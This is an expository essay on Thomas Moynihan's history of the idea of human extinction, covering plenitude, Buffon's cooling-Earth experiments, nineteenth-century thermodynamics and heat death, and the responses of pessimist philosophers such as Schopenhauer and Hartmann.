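# Thomas Moynihan on heat death, pessimism and human extinction in the nineteenth century

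## Moynihan's history of the idea of human extinction

Heat death is the state in which the universe has no usable differences of energy left, so no life or work is possible. Physicists first forecast it in the mid-nineteenth century, at about the time they worked out that the sun must also go cold. Some philosophers, historians and novelists drew bleak conclusions from both forecasts. Thomas Moynihan, a UK-based historian of ideas, treats that episode as part of the longer history of how people came to believe that the human species could disappear for good.

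Moynihan took a doctorate at Oriel College, Oxford, with the thesis *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), and is now a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to his profile page there. His book *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020) covers the same subject for a wider audience. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its long-term potential. In the introduction, which Urbanomic released as *Why a History of the Future?*, Moynihan calls human extinction "a comparatively novel idea" that somebody had to discover, like general relativity. In an essay for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, he writes that the idea first appeared in the eighteenth century, before anyone had formulated the second law of thermodynamics, the law that the energy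 available for work runs down.

### Apocalypse and extinction

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction much later because he defines it as the permanent disappearance of the species while the physical universe carries on without it. A religious apocalypse, from a word meaning "unveiling", reveals a moral order. God judges the living and the dead, or the gods begin creation again, and whatever mattered lives on in some form. Moynihan writes that apocalypse secures "a sense of an ending", whereas extinction, which reveals nothing to anybody, is "the ending of sense".

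Ancient and early modern writers could describe the destruction of all mankind, but Moynihan argues that most of them did not think of it as permanent, because they took it for granted that mankind would come back. This assumption rests on the principle of plenitude, which the American historian Arthur Lovejoy named in 1936. It holds that every real possibility is realised at some time, so nothing of value is lost for good. On this view, if human beings died out, they would eventually exist again, because they are possible. In an interview on the FUTURES Podcast, *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he borrows a distinction from biology between extirpation, the loss of a species from one place, and extinction, its loss everywhere and for ever. For most of history, he says, people had only the concept of extirpation.

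His best example is the geologist Charles Lyell, whose *Principles of Geology* came out in the 1830s. Naturalists had agreed by the 1790s that many prehistoric species had vanished. Lyell accepted this but still held that the order of nature was constant, so the right conditions would bring back the right animals. "The iguanodon might reappear in the woods", he wrote. Lyell's sentence is about reptiles, and Moynihan himself infers that the same applied to people, but at least one contemporary made the same inference. The theologian Edward Nares, writing a few years after Lyell, announced "Here then is no extinction for us." Lyell later gave up his position. In private notebooks of the late 1850s, with Darwin's theory in mind, he concluded that the law of extinction must be the same for man as for animals, although he still expected more intelligent beings to follow us.

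Moynihan concludes from this case that evidence of dead species was not enough on its own. People also had to stop assuming that nature is arranged to preserve valuable things. He credits Enlightenment philosophy, above all Immanuel Kant, with separating what is from what ought to be.

An account in Salon (2023) tells the earlier part of the story differently, with Christianity as the main obstacle to the idea of human extinction. Its reasoning is that humanity as a whole cannot end if every human being has an immortal soul, and that God's plan for the cosmos needs human beings in it. In this account, the ancients could entertain at least a weak form of the idea, which Christianity then ruled out. The disagreement is partly over what counts as the idea of human extinction. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but Moynihan does not count this because Lucretius also believed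 that time makes good every loss.

### The four phases

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, sets the whole history out as a timeline in four phases.

Moynihan calls the period from prehistory to 1600 "indestructible value". Plato described cataclysms that destroyed earlier humanities, but as part of a cycle that would always bring humanity back. Medieval logic weakened this assumption slightly. Around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham used a thought experiment to consider a possible world without human minds, though they remained sure that God would never create one.

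"Cosmic nonchalance" covers 1600 to 1800. Astronomers accepted that planets and suns can perish, but they supposed that the universe was full of other inhabited planets, so the loss of one hardly mattered. Edmond Halley suggested that comets had wiped out earlier worlds of living things, and that civilisation had re-emerged each time. In The Conversation's *The end of the world*, Moynihan describes a dinner party in the 1760s at which someone asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct. Diderot said yes, but that the two-legged animal called man would return after several million years.

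The new idea first appeared in this same period, as a doubt. In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described the usual cycle of ruin and renewal without saying that people would return after the next ruin. A shocked reviewer asked him whether they would. Le Cat replied that there were enough buried bones to satisfy the curiosity of the new world's inhabitants, "if there be any". About twenty years later, Baron d'Holbach said outright that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear irreversibly with it. Moynihan does not claim that these few writers represented the views of their time.

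Moynihan calls the years from 1800 to 1950 the phase of "cosmic loneliness". More and more people suspected that most of the universe is empty and hostile to life. In Moynihan's summary, many accepted human extinction as irreversible and plausible, "but not yet a pressing probability". The next phase, "astronomical value", begins in about 1950, when nuclear weapons made extinction a matter of government policy.

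The scheme is coarse, and Moynihan warns of "massive, broad overgeneralisations" before he begins to present it in the FUTURES Podcast interview. He also describes conceptual inertia there, meaning that an old assumption can survive inside a new theory. This is why Lyell could still expect the iguanodon to return three decades into the lonely phase.

Moynihan's entry for 1859, the year of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, is open to a more serious challenge. He writes that evolutionary theory encouraged confidence in human progress, and that fears of degeneration eclipsed fears of extinction. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a critical review of *X-Risk*, argues that no other text did more than Darwin's to change thinking about human extinction in the English-speaking world of that century, because it presented extinction as slow and ordinary, and therefore as something one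 might plan against. Harper also complains that the word "eugenics" never occurs in the book, although several of the early twentieth-century writers whom Moynihan admires were eugenicists. They feared biological decline because they thought it could end civilisation or the species. If Harper is right about them, fears of degeneration and extinction were less separate than the 1859 entry suggests.

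### Buffon's cooling Earth

Well before this, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, had estimated when life on Earth would end. He supposed that the planet began as a molten ball and had been losing its original heat ever since. He went to his forge in Burgundy to find out how fast it was cooling.

Poirier (2017), in *About the age of the Earth*, describes the experiment, which Buffon published in 1775. Buffon heated ten wrought-iron balls, from half an inch to five inches across, until they were white-hot. He timed how long each took to cool enough for a person to hold it for a second without being burned, and how long it took to reach room temperature. He judged the latter by touch, keeping an unheated ball of the same size beside the heated one, feeling both at once and waiting until they seemed equally cold. He argued that our senses are better than instruments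 at telling when two things are the same.

Both times turned out to be proportional to the diameter of the ball. In small objects this is because the stored heat grows with the volume, as the cube of the radius *R*, while the surface through which it escapes grows as the square. The cooling time therefore grows as *R*³/*R*², or *R*. Buffon extrapolated this linear relationship from five inches to the diameter of the Earth and calculated that a globe made entirely of iron would have needed 100,696 years to reach the Earth's present temperature. Because the Earth is mostly not iron, he also timed balls of other materials. For a mixture of glass, sandstone, limestone, marble and iron-bearing matter, he got 33,911 years until one could touch the surface and 74,047 years until it reached today's temperature.

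Moynihan reports in *The bookends of time* that Buffon estimated the Earth to be about 74,832 years old and expected it to stay habitable for about another 93,291 years. According to the Geological Society, Buffon admitted in print that this age looked too short to fit the evidence of the rock strata, and his notebooks show that he privately thought three million years more accurate.

He was wrong by far more than that, and Poirier explains why. The straight-line rule holds only while a cooling body has nearly the same temperature throughout. Engineers test for this with the Biot number, *hR*/*k*, which must stay below about 0.1. Here *h* measures how readily heat leaves the surface, *R* is the radius, and *k* measures how readily the material conducts heat. Poirier calculates from Buffon's own timings that the rule fails for balls of more than about 17 centimetres in radius. Buffon's largest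 had a radius of 6.5 centimetres, so his measurements were sound, but the Earth's Biot number is around four million.

Buffon's error matters less to the history of ideas than the kind of claim he was making. In the 1770s, before thermodynamics existed, he used an experiment to predict when the Earth would freeze and never again support life. He based the prediction on the Earth's own heat, left over from its beginning, and not on the death of the sun or any general law about energy.

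Buffon had not entirely given up plenitude either. In 1777 he asked what would happen if a disaster killed every organism on the planet at once, and answered that life would arise again, with the same species as before. He therefore found it easier to imagine that a planet could die than that a species could be lost forever. In Moynihan's account, this changed only with Darwin, because if every creature needs parents, a species with no survivors cannot return.

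### The last man in fiction, 1805 to 1826

Novelists and poets had meanwhile begun to imagine human extinction. In his timeline, Moynihan credits the first fiction about a "last man" to Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, a French priest who killed himself in 1805. *Le Dernier Homme* was published after his death. The publisher of the English translation passed it off as an original work, according to *Cousin de Grainville, Jean-Baptiste* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

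In the novel, which Redford (2014) summarises, the human race has become sterile and is dying out, with only one fertile man, Omegarus, and one fertile woman left. They plan to have children, but Omegarus sees a vision of their degenerate descendants, understands that God intends humanity to end, and leaves her. The world ends violently soon afterwards. Only the sterility sounds modern. Todeschini (2025) places the book in an "allegorical and theological framework", and by Moynihan's definitions it is closer to apocalypse than to extinction, because the end has a purpose and the world does not outlast mankind.

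Byron's poem "Darkness" contains no such purpose. Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in 1815, and the dust it threw into the stratosphere ruined weather and harvests around the world the next year. Storms kept Byron, Percy Shelley and Mary Shelley indoors in Switzerland, where they talked about humanity's long-term prospects, and Byron then wrote about a sun that goes out and an Earth that freezes in the dark. The Conversation article presents the group's work as the first popular fiction about human extinction. The group already knew the idea of a frozen future. Percy Shelley called the cooling that Buffon predicted "the great Winter", according to BRANCH's *Époques de la nature*, an entry on Buffon's book. Byron instead has the sun "extinguish'd", and gives no physical explanation. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential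 Risk*, he wondered whether people might one day use steam to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Moynihan sees this as part of the same discovery, since a species that can imagine its own end can start to think about preventing it.

In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills only people, whereas everything dies in "Darkness", including plants and animals. The University of Sydney's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man is a prophecy of life* (2020) points out that other species flourish as the survivors dwindle, and that critics, by then tired of last-man stories, missed this difference. Moynihan calls the novel the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which nonhuman nature continues, and summarizes its lesson as "Our end is not the end of the world."

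Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that hardly any films properly represent human extinction, because they leave somebody alive to look back on what has gone. The same is true of Shelley's novel, in which a shrinking band of survivors watches other species flourish. Byron leaves nobody alive in "Darkness", where the world is "manless, lifeless".

### The entry for 1865

Heat death enters the timeline after all this, in a two-sentence entry that is one of sixteen for the phase of cosmic loneliness. Moynihan records under 1865 that the German physicist Rudolf Clausius named entropy, a measure that rises as heat spreads out and less of it can be turned into work, and theorised the heat death of the universe. He mentions the "gloomy visions" this provoked from writers like the American historian Henry Adams and the German author Oswald Spengler, and judges that heat death "seems far off enough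 to not be pressing".

The death of the sun has a somewhat larger role in *The bookends of time*. There Moynihan says that scientists concluded from thermodynamics that the sun would definitely die, and with it any living world around it, while most people still assumed that the universe as a whole had no age and no limit. Heat death is therefore a late and limited episode in his history. It arrived about a century after the first naturalistic speculation about human extinction, and eighty years before nuclear weapons, which in his view made the subject urgent.

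## How physics set an end to the sun and the universe

The second law of thermodynamics came out of a question about steam engines. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a perfect engine could get from a given amount of heat. The physicist Stephen Wolfram recounts in *How Did We Get Here?* that Carnot's answer was a maximum that depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies the heat and the cold body that receives the rest.

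When heat flows from a hot body to a colder one, their total entropy rises, though no energy is lost. Each body's entropy changes by the heat it gains or loses divided by its absolute temperature. If 1,000 joules flow from a body at 600 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, and both are so large that their temperatures hardly change, the hot body loses 1,000/600, or 1.67 joules per kelvin, and the cold one gains 1,000/300, or 3.33. The total rises by about 1.67 joules per kelvin. A perfect engine between the two bodies would have turned a fraction 1 − 300/600 of the heat, or 500 joules, into work, but the direct flow produces none. Returning the 1,000 joules to the hot body would take at least 500 joules of work. Between two bodies at the same temperature, the fraction is zero. In heat death, everything in the universe is at the same temperature, so no heat can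 be turned into work.

The historian of science Helge Kragh (2016) describes in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* how two physicists turned Carnot's result into a general law. Rudolf Clausius wrote in 1850 that no self-acting machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published much the same principle in 1851. In 1865 Clausius defined the difference in entropy between two states as Δ*S* = ∫ d*Q*/*T*, the sum of the small amounts of heat d*Q* that a system absorbs in a reversible change, each divided by the temperature *T* at that moment. He added that the entropy of an isolated system tends towards a maximum. Kelvin found entropy too abstract and kept referring to the "dissipation" of energy.

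### From engines to the universe

Kelvin had already applied the principle to the Earth in 1852, in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*. Much of this short paper concerns machinery. He calculates, for instance, that even the best steam engines waste at least three-quarters of the work spent on friction. He then concludes that the Earth must once have been "unfit for the habitation of man as at present constituted", and must become so again within a finite time, which he does not specify, unless operations occur that are impossible under the known laws of nature. Kelvin believed that only "Creative Power" could make or destroy energy, so this condition leaves room for God to intervene.

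Later that year the engineer William Rankine summarised Kelvin's conclusion in broader terms, saying that all matter would reach the same temperature and there would be "an end of all physical phænomena" (quoted in a Vatican Observatory series on the second law). Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physician and physicist, then presented the forecast to a general audience in a lecture at Königsberg on 7 February 1854. He said that if the universe continued undisturbed, all force would turn into heat and all heat would reach equilibrium. Kragh credits Helmholtz with first extending heat death from the solar system to the cosmos, although Rankine's summary had already covered all matter.

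Helmholtz also said that the law allowed the human race "a long but not an endless existence", and that the race would have to bear the thought of its death as each person does. He used the apocalyptic phrase "day of judgment" for this end, though his account involves no judgment and describes something much closer to extinction.

The forecast of the universe's heat death was already more than ten years old in 1865, when Moynihan's timeline has Clausius theorising it. Clausius had by then defended it against Rankine, who suggested in 1852 that the ether, the medium physicists thought filled space, might gather scattered heat back into new stores of energy. Clausius replied in 1864 that if Rankine were right, physicists would have to give up the second law.

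### How long the sun could last

Nobody could say when the universe would reach equilibrium, but physicists could estimate how long the sun would last. They knew roughly how much heat it gives off, because the French physicist Claude Pouillet had measured the strength of sunlight in 1838. No chemical fire could keep up that output. Kelvin's first explanation, in 1854, was that meteors heat the sun by falling into it. This required 100 Earth masses of meteors every 4,750 years, and he reckoned that the sun would probably not keep up its present activity for much more than another 300,000 years. Kragh calls Kelvin's paper the first attempt to calculate the end of the sun's life from physical theory. But there was no sign of so many meteors, and by the 1870s scientists had all but abandoned the theory.

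Helmholtz proposed a better source of the sun's heat in his Königsberg lecture. If the sun formed from a thin cloud that collapsed under its own gravity, the falling matter gained speed and then lost it in collisions, producing heat. The sun could go on producing heat by shrinking. The energy released is of the order of *GM*²/*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the sun's mass and *R* its radius. With modern values this is (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (1.99 × 10³⁰)² / (6.96 × 10⁸), or about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules. The sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second, so this energy would last about 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 30 million years.

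The exact number depends on how matter is spread through the sun. Helmholtz assumed uniform density, which multiplies the energy by 3/5, and his figures imply a total of about 23 million years. A sun that is denser towards its centre would have released more energy. But Helmholtz did not know that a contracting ball of gas keeps half of the released energy as internal heat and radiates only the rest. With that correction, the total for a uniform sun falls to about 10 million years. None of these adjustments gives the hundreds of millions of years that many geologists wanted for the Earth's past.

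The calculation gives the energy the sun released in shrinking to its present size, so it limits how long the sun can already have been shining. How long it will keep shining depends on how much further it can shrink. Helmholtz estimated in 1871 that it could shine for another 17 million years before it became as dense as the Earth.

Kelvin came round to a version of this theory in *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* (1862), where he applied the second law to set limits on the sun's life. He put the sun's original store of heat at 10 million times its present yearly output, and possibly at 50 or 100 million times because of the greater density near the centre. In the text he reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (1889), he wrote that the sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. People could not expect enough light and heat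 for "many million years longer", he added, unless there were "sources now unknown to us". There were such sources, as the discovery of radioactivity would suggest about forty years later. In the meantime Kelvin grew more confident, and by 1887 he allowed the sun at most 20 million years of past sunshine and only 5 or 6 million more.

### Life around other suns

Predicting the heat death of the universe requires more assumptions than predicting the death of the sun. The sun will die if it has a limited store of energy and never gets back what it radiates. To forecast heat death, a physicist must also treat the whole universe as one isolated system and assume that the second law holds for all of it. The death of the sun would also have more limited consequences, because the other stars would go on shining and anyone living near them would be unaffected.

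Because of this difference, Moynihan can say in *The bookends of time* that people who accepted the sun's death still "largely assumed" that the cosmos was ageless. An eternity of chances would then bring back even very unlikely things, including human beings. Moynihan gives the example of Arnold Taylor, an English village clergyman who wrote to a science magazine in 1901, alarmed by a book's claim that there might be no humans on other planets. As late as 1929, the Nobel laureate physicist Robert Millikan expected that on some Earth or other, a billion years from now, "the development of man still may be going on". The French astronomer Camille Flammarion offered the same comfort in a novel of the 1890s, in which people like us have always inhabited other worlds and the future will resemble the past. For anyone who believed this, the death of the sun was only a local loss, and the old principle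 of plenitude still held for the universe as a whole.

Moynihan also writes that Charles Darwin "once alluded, furtively, to an evolutionary 'fresh start'" after the sun's death. Darwin's phrase comes from a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker of 9 February 1865, which the Darwin Correspondence Project has published. Hooker had complained of the slow progress of man. Darwin answered that everyone has a "pet horror", and that his was the sun cooling "& we all freezing" after millions of years of progress. He wrote that there would be "probably no fresh start" until our own planetary system had turned back into red-hot gas. The passage reads more like a complaint than a hope, since Darwin allows for a new beginning only in our own system, after everything in it has gone, and doesn't mention other suns.

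Darwin's *Autobiography*, which he began in 1876, is bleaker. In a passage quoted on the page *physical eschathology*, he mentions that some great body might dash into the sun and give it fresh life, but finds it "an intolerable thought" that man "and all other sentient beings" are doomed to annihilation. If he had taken comfort in people living around other stars, this would have been the place to say so. He is therefore a weak example for Moynihan's claim, though Taylor and Millikan are good ones.

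### The dispute over cosmic entropy

Kragh's work on the wider dispute mostly supports Moynihan's account of what people believed, but it suggests that the belief in an ageless universe was much less of an untested assumption. The second law of thermodynamics gave defenders of this belief a serious problem. If the universe had existed for ever, its entropy would already have reached the maximum. Stars are still burning, so it has not, and the universe must have a finite age. Many Christians concluded that God had created it. Kragh calls this the entropic creation argument. In *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe* (2017), he writes that it was hotly debated from about 1865 to 1915, more by philosophers and theologians than by astronomers, and that it did not lead to general acceptance of a universe of finite age.

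The argument only works if the second law applies to the universe as a whole. Kragh notes in *Max Weinstein* (2019) that people often took the law to apply only to a finite universe, so anyone who thought the universe infinite could ignore the problem. Others suggested that something would reverse the running-down, such as Rankine's ether or collisions between dead stars. According to *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012), also by Kragh, Soviet scientists and philosophers were still giving essentially the same two replies in the mid-twentieth century.

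Religion and politics did much to shape which answer people gave. In *A Sense of Crisis* (2012), Kragh describes how heat death became part of the *Kulturkampf*, the conflict between the German state and the Catholic Church in the 1870s and 1880s. Many Catholic thinkers insisted that heat death was inevitable, and some used it as evidence for creation. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, called it "a very absurd theory" in 1869 and preferred an infinite universe in which colliding stars would restart evolution. The philosopher Herbert Spencer rejected heat death because it did not fit his system, which was built on progress. In *Religion, Philosophy, and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1974), Finn found that writers' views on whether the law was universal varied more with their philosophy and religion than with the evidence. Finn had a stake in the question, because he hoped for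 a hidden process that would balance entropy out, but Kragh's cases support his finding.

The Austrian physical chemist Joseph Loschmidt complained in 1876 of the "terroristic nimbus" that made the second law look like the annihilating principle of all life in the universe. He thought he had just removed the cause for despair, though people often quote his complaint as an expression of it. He believed that the sun and stars alternate for ever between hot and cold, and told his readers that they could "take comfort" in an inexhaustible supply of usable heat. His complaint counts both for and against Moynihan. Loschmidt still expected an eternal universe, but he knew that the second law threatened life everywhere, not only around our sun, and felt obliged to argue against it.

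His colleague Ludwig Boltzmann found a subtler way out in the 1890s. Boltzmann explained heat by the motion of molecules, and entropy by the number of ways they can be arranged. Entropy rises because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber orderly ones, so a fall is possible but extremely unlikely. A fall of Δ*S* is less probable than an equal rise by a factor of about e raised to the power Δ*S*/*k*, where *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For the 1,000 joules in the earlier example, the factor is a one followed by about 5 × 10²² zeros. Given endless time, even a fall that improbable would happen. Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might already be in equilibrium, with our part of it a chance fluctuation.

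Boltzmann's view fits Moynihan's account well because it lets whatever is possible recur sooner or later. It is less comforting than Flammarion's, however, since nearly all of Boltzmann's universe is dead nearly all of the time. He accepted heat death as the normal condition and denied only that it was final.

Some scientists accepted the whole forecast. The physicist Balfour Stewart wrote in 1870 that the principle drives us "to contemplate the death of the universe". The Austrian meteorologist Wilhelm Trabert, whom Kragh discusses in *The rise and fall of cosmical physics* (2013), saw no difficulty in a universe that contains a finite amount of matter and ends in heat death. He even called maximum entropy the universe's goal. Moynihan allows for such exceptions with the word "largely".

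Two of Moynihan's explanations for why heat death did not alarm people are also in tension. In the 1865 entry of his timeline, he attributes this to how far off it was. In *The bookends of time*, he writes that people did not think the universe would die at all. Kragh's evidence favours the second explanation, at least for those who joined the debate, since they would hardly have spent decades looking for ways to avoid heat death if they had merely thought it remote.

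### Torres's rival chronology

The philosopher Émile Torres gives the physics of the 1850s a much larger role. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) organises its first part around "existential moods" and gives its third chapter to entropy. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) defines an existential mood as a public mood that arises from the answers people take for granted about whether human extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether it could happen soon, and whether it is inevitable in the end. On Torres's account, the second law brought in a mood of distant but certain doom.

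In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), which treats Christianity as the main obstacle to the idea of human extinction, Torres argues that Christianity's decline in the nineteenth century made permanent extinction conceivable. At the same time, physicists discovered "the first credible threat to our collective existence". Torres is therefore not claiming that the second law created the idea of extinction. Earlier disaster stories about comets and floods had little evidence behind them, and few people took them seriously. The 2026 essay also mentions Byron's "Darkness" and Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, both of which came before the physics.

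Torres and Moynihan both distinguish permanent disappearance from disappearance followed by a return, so their dates are directly comparable. Moynihan has the better evidence for when the idea of permanent disappearance arose, since d'Holbach and Buffon both wrote in the 1770s, about eighty years before the second law of thermodynamics.

Torres is more convincing about credibility. Most physicists and astronomers accepted the contraction theory for some forty years, and Buffon never had that support. Darwin called the cooling of the sun an idea, "or rather I presume certainty". In the *Autobiography* he adds that the destruction of our world will seem less dreadful to those who fully believe in the immortal soul. Darwin felt the effect of both the physics and the loss of faith, and he pairs them almost exactly as Torres does. The German Catholics are hard to reconcile with this pairing, because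 they embraced heat death as support for their faith.

It is less clear when the idea of heat death spread. Torres writes that people "immediately" saw what the law implied and that heat death "spread like wildfire". Kelvin, Rankine and Helmholtz did see it at once, but Kragh dates the endless public discussion of heat death from the 1870s onwards. Torres's own examples are also late, namely Loschmidt in 1876, the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley in 1883, and then H. G. Wells and Bertrand Russell. Maudsley's last families, in snow huts near the equator, are victims of a cooling sun rather than of the heat death of the universe. Torres tends to conflate the two, and in Salon gives "tens of millions of years" as the forecast for the end of everything, when that was the forecast for the sun. Not every dying sun in Victorian writing comes from thermodynamics, either. Kragh quotes Tennyson's "murmurs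 from the dying Sun" as an expression of the new laws, but dates the line to 1849, a year before Clausius stated the second law.

To settle how far the physics changed ordinary belief, a historian would need a broad sample of sermons, newspapers, school textbooks and popular science from about 1780 to 1900, rather than more quotations from famous writers. The historian would have to record whether each author thought humanity could end for good, and why. If few authors thought so until the 1850s and many did afterwards, usually because the sun was cooling, Torres would be right about the turning point. If the number had been rising steadily since the fossil discoveries of the 1790s, the second law would have added another reason for a belief that was already spreading. The historian could use the same sample to test Moynihan's claim about other suns. Torres concedes in passing that most reputable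 scientists of the time believed in extraterrestrial civilisations, but that does not show how many readers who learned that the sun would go out expected human beings to survive elsewhere.

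## How pessimists and novelists responded to a dying world

Darwin hated the thought of a frozen Earth because he wanted humanity to last. Other writers had called for humanity to end decades before physicists worked out that the sun would die. Moynihan, in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, names the Marquis de Sade as the first to call human extinction desirable. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer followed about twenty years later. Moynihan argues that neither managed to imagine a final extinction.

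### Sade, Schopenhauer and the need for sufferers

In *Philosophy in the Bedroom*, published in 1795, soon after the Reign of Terror, Sade wrote that if the human species vanished, nothing in nature would change and the stars would keep to their courses. He cited the lost species that Buffon had counted, whose loss had not affected nature. This is close to extinction in Moynihan's sense, but Sade added that destruction is one of nature's chief laws, so anyone who wiped out the human race would be doing nature a service. In *Juliette*, a few years later, he wrote that "nothing would be more desirable than the total extinction of humankind".

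Moynihan's objection starts from the principle of plenitude, which holds that the universe is always as full of value as it can be, so anything valuable that disappears must come back. Sade kept this picture but replaced value with destruction. Destruction needs victims, so if humanity died out and nothing replaced it, the universe would be less destructive than it could be. New victims must therefore appear. Sade accepted this himself, writing that our disappearance would reinvigorate nature, which would then produce "new constructions". Moynihan compares this with Diderot's two-legged animal, which also returns after its extinction. In both cases nothing is lost for good, although Sade's creatures return in order to suffer.

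Schopenhauer's *The World as Will and Representation*, published at the end of 1818 but dated 1819, turned philosophical pessimism, the view that non-existence is better than existence, into a system. If everyone adopted the chaste, ascetic life he recommended, "the human race would die out". Moynihan thinks Schopenhauer made the same mistake as Sade, because he also held that we live in the worst of all possible worlds and that, after thousands of years of death and decay, "there is still nothing lost".

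The objection works less well here. Hassan explains in *The Varieties of Pessimism* that Schopenhauer took a possible world to be one that can "exist and persist". Schopenhauer argued that a slight change in the atmosphere or in the planets' orbits would make life unviable, so the world could not be any worse and still survive. This argument describes a world on the edge of collapse and does not imply that its sufferers must last for ever. Hassan adds that Schopenhauer came to the argument late, did not return to it, and did not need it to show that life is not worth living.

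Schopenhauer's metaphysics gives Moynihan a better case. Schopenhauer believed that everything is fundamentally a single blind striving, which he called will, and that the death of individual creatures does not diminish it. He wrote that the misery of animals would continue for all eternity, "or until the crust of the planet breaks apart once more". The words "once more" suggest that he expected the cycle to repeat.

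None of this pessimism came from thermodynamics. Schopenhauer published his main work six years before Carnot wrote about steam engines and more than thirty before Clausius stated the second law. His central argument was that desire is painful and its satisfaction brief, so a creature that gets what it wants soon wants something else. That argument would apply just as well if the sun burned for ever. Hassan points out that Schopenhauer did not want to rest his case on a list of miseries, because a critic could always answer that life might improve.

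A philosophical pessimist also has little reason to be upset by heat death. If non-existence is better than existence, the end of all life is an improvement. Darwin had nearly the opposite attitude. The cooling sun distressed him because he thought something precious would be lost.

### Hartmann's plan to end the universe

The fifth chapter of Moynihan's *X-Risk* is about omnicide, human extinction caused by human action. It covers three reasons for giving up on humanity's future: that suffering fills the world, that it is arrogant to put human beings first, and that extinction would release some greater potential. Moynihan discusses Schopenhauer's follower Eduard von Hartmann in *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?*, a November 2020 article in The Conversation.

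Hartmann was 27 when his *Philosophy of the Unconscious* made him famous in 1869. He thought Schopenhauer's remedy, human extinction through chastity, was too small. Another self-conscious species would evolve and "perpetuate the misery of existence", and there was probably life on other planets too. He concluded that intelligent beings must end the whole universe. His objection to Schopenhauer is close to Moynihan's own.

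*The Eternal Return* (D'Iorio, 2014) explains how Hartmann thought this would work. Before the world began, there was one unconscious substance, which combined an irrational will with a rational idea. The world came about because the will began to will for no reason. History is the slow correction of this mistake, as conscious beings develop who can learn that happiness is impossible. They have to see through three illusions: that they are already happy, that they will be happy after death, and that their descendants will be happy. Once enough of the world's will has turned against living, a collective decision ends everything. In a passage quoted by The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, Hartmann calls this the last moment, "after which there shall be no more volition, activity, or time".

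In this scheme, the end comes through a decision, independently of the second law of thermodynamics. The dying sun is only a deadline for humanity. Hartmann hoped that if humanity failed, beings on some other planet might succeed long after our sun had frozen.

Moynihan's argument against Sade does not apply unchanged to Hartmann. Hartmann thought this was the best of all possible worlds, though still worse than none, so he did not believe that the universe has to maintain a maximum of suffering. But he had trouble showing that the end would be final. Once the world had stopped, the will would be back where it was before the beginning, free to start again or not. Hartmann put the chance of a restart at ½, and was reassured that the chance of *n* restarts in a row would then be (½)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten restarts.

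He should have found it less so. However many restarts have already happened, the chance of the next one is still ½. His own figures imply an average of one more universe after this one, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The restarts would eventually stop, because the chance that they go on for ever is zero.

Two German philosophers, Eugen Dühring and Otto Caspari, replied that repetition was certain. Caspari argued that infinite time has already passed, so if the world could end for good, it would have done so long ago. If it can start again, it has already done so countless times and will continue to. Hartmann answered that the original will stands outside time, but conceded that if it were in time, the chance of a restart would be 1. Whether Moynihan's objection applies to Hartmann therefore depends on whether time can continue after the world ends.

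Moynihan's own objection is that Hartmann confuses getting rid of suffering with getting rid of sufferers. We could remove the causes of pain instead, and Moynihan mentions the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks genetic engineering might eventually do so. The psychologist James Sully made a similar point in 1877, when he asked whether the excess of misery was a fixed quantity. Hartmann could answer that hope for future happiness is the third illusion. But he claimed to argue from experience, so any lasting reduction in pain would count against him more than against Schopenhauer.

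Moynihan describes Hartmann's ending as a "shockwave of deadly euthanasia" spreading out from the Earth. Ignacio Moya rejects this kind of reading in *Pessimism and Human Extinction*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. He argues that Schopenhauer and Hartmann wanted extinction only as a free choice, after long education, and that neither would have killed people who wished to live. Moya is right that Hartmann's plan requires humanity to agree. But it would still be omnicide, and it would also kill animals and beings on other planets, who would have no say.

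### Mainländer's decaying God

Philipp Mainländer, another of Schopenhauer's followers, published *The Philosophy of Redemption* in 1876. He believed that God had ceased to exist by breaking up into the universe, which Woolfe (2020), in *Pessimism and Pandeism*, calls a pessimistic form of pandeism. According to Gámez, in *Aniquilación y extinción*, Mainländer saw this break-up as God's first and only act, which everything in the world continues by moving from being towards non-being. Mainländer thought that humanity moves the same way under a law of suffering, and will probably die out once it has founded an ideal state.

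Gámez traces the idea to Mainländer's metaphysics, although it sounds like thermodynamics and came a quarter of a century after the second law. In heat death, all the energy still exists but is spread too evenly for anyone to use. Mainländer instead thought that the total force in the world was shrinking, which contradicts the conservation of energy, and that eventually nothing would be left.

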